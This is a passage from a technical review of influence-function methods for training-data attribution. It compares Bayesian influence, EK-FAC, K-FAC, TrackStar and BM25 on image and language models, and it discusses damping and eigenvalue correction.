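The covariance also includes curvature effects that the classical formula leaves out. In the earlier example with data 1, 2 and 3, a new observation of 6 and a query value of 5, the classical formula predicted a change of −4 in the query's loss. Without the pull (γ = 0), the sampled parameter has mean 2 and variance 1/3, and the Bayesian influence is −4.06. The actual change was −2.5. The extra term doesn't help here because both formulas treat the effect as proportional to the new example's weight.

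Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian approach with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, repeating the whole experiment five times. The two methods had the same LDS within the margin of error, with EK-FAC slightly ahead on larger datasets and slightly behind on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian approach.

The paper treats EK-FAC as the state of the art for this comparison, but EK-FAC did much worse than ASTRA on the same network and dataset, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The two studies' setups differ, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, a tie with EK-FAC on this network doesn't show whether either method comes close to what an accurate inverse would achieve.

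For larger models, Kreer and colleagues measured only computation. They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries on language models from the Pythia family, and the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models. The test favored the Bayesian method because the work of fitting EK-FAC was spread over few queries, and the task was to find the influence of every token on every other token. The Bayesian method computes all these influences from the same forward passes, while EK-FAC needs a separate scoring pass for each token. Kreer and colleagues expect EK-FAC to be more efficient with many queries and one score per sequence.

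More data doesn't remove the error from EK-FAC's Kronecker structure, while drawing more samples should improve the Bayesian estimate. In practice, though, the sampler may explore the region around the trained weights unevenly, and nobody yet has a principled way to choose γ and the amount of noise.

### Do the top-ranked examples have the expected property?

People who use influence functions on language models usually read the top of the list, so Sindlinger and colleagues tested how accurate the top of the list is. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences that contain the property. They kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these queries, so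 a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

Four of the properties were grammatical:

- reflexive pronouns that match their subject ("the boy hurt himself")
- words such as "any" and "anymore" that normally need a negation
- quantifiers after "there are" ("there are few cars")
- word order in certain questions with "which".

The other properties were facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and the researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two. This should cancel influence unrelated to the property.

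They compared three methods, all on gradients compressed by random projection:

- GradSim makes no curvature correction and measures the similarity of the compressed gradients.
- TrackStar uses the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients themselves, computed with the real training labels, so its matrix is an empirical Fisher. It mixes the matrix for the training data with one for the queries, which reduces the weight of directions that many queries share.
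- K-FAC uses A ⊗ S with sampled labels.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. With the best method and the largest models, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property was up to 86% for quantifiers after "there are", at most 51% for the negation-dependent words and the questions, 30% for reflexives, and at most 35% for facts.

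TrackStar may do better on facts because it discounts directions that the queries share. The fact queries reuse a few templates, such as "X was born in Y", and a method that doesn't discount the template may find sentences that merely resemble it.

BM25, a search method based on shared words, found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time. The correct and incorrect sentences in each reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so matching the pronoun is enough to find them. BM25 did as well as the best influence method on the questions and worse in the other cases.

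The influence scores may be right even when the percentage is low, because many top-ranked sentences without the property contained related evidence. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee has no reflexive pronoun, but it can still teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The same was true of facts. In K-FAC's results for a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences that mention one part may still help the model by making the right answer more familiar. The test can't distinguish this help from errors in the scores, because the researchers didn't retrain the model without those sentences.

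Some results were artefacts of the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every corrected gradient to length 1 so that a few sentences with huge gradients don't dominate. This gives very short texts more weight, and 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments with no finite verb, such as the dateline of a news report.

Other studies of facts found similar limits. Bao and colleagues traced answers from BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, to sentences containing the relevant fact. They wanted the influence of pretraining data on the fine-tuned model, so their score uses an EK-FAC inverse for each stage:

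∇fᵀ(G_ft + λ_ft I)⁻¹(G_pt + λ_pt I)⁻¹∇L_pt(z).

Here "pt" means pretraining and "ft" means fine-tuning. The extra inverse assumes that fine-tuning kept the weights close to their pretrained values. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the method found the right sentences more often than ordinary influence functions, gradient dot products or BM25, though far from always. At 10⁻⁴, its advantage over gradient dot products nearly disappeared, as expected with heavy damping.

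Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of queries.

### Does eigenvalue correction help?

Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC in their main experiments because EK-FAC brought no clear gain. They compared the two on 500,000 sentences per grammatical property. The table shows the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, at a damping of 0.1.

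| Method | Reflexives | "There are" | Questions | Negation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, then compression | 37.3 | 90.0 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
| K-FAC, then compression | 37.6 | 88.8 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC combined with compression | 33.6 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |

The eigenvalue correction raised the mean by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with one training run per model. Moving K-FAC's correction into the compression step made scoring much faster but lowered the mean by 1.8 points. On a smaller set of queries, the rankings from K-FAC and EK-FAC had a correlation of at least 0.97.

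In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the correction consistently improved the LDS. The results are compatible because several differences between the tests make the correction matter less in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

Damping probably has the largest effect on how much eigenvalue errors change the influence scores. If K-FAC gives an eigenvalue of 0.1 where the measured value is 0.01, its inverse without damping is ten times too small in that direction. With a damping term λ of 1, the two inverses divide by 1.1 and 1.01, a difference of 9%. Hong and colleagues used no damping and a sharp cut-off, and eigenvalue errors affect the scores most under those conditions.

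The measures are also sensitive to different errors. The LDS depends on the sum of hundreds of scores, so small errors in the same direction can add up. A list of the top ten sentences changes only if an error moves a sentence into or out of it. The percentage of those ten with the property changes only if a sentence that has the property replaces one that doesn't, or the reverse. Many thousands of sentences in the corpus contain a reflexive pronoun, and swapping one of them for another leaves the percentage the same.

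Compression and scaling may hide some of the remaining differences. Random projection adds noise to every score, and scaling the corrected gradients to length 1 removes any error in their overall length. Each training example was also a single sentence, which has fewer correlations between tokens for EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues to capture than a sequence of 512 tokens.

Network size is a less convincing explanation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' diffusion models were much larger than Hong and colleagues' networks, and eigenvalue correction still raised their LDS, even with the best damping for each method. A user who needs to predict the effect of removing data therefore has good reason to make the extra pass over the training set, though someone who only wants to read the ten most influential sentences may not notice the difference.

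The same comparison raised a doubt about storing query gradients at low rank. Rank 32 had barely changed Grosse and colleagues' scores, but when Sindlinger and colleagues used it, the resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the compressed methods. The compressed methods aren't exact either, so their random projection may cause much of the disagreement. Although the rankings disagreed about most of the corpus, they were almost equally good at the top, where the percentage of top-ten sentences with the property differed by at most 6 points.
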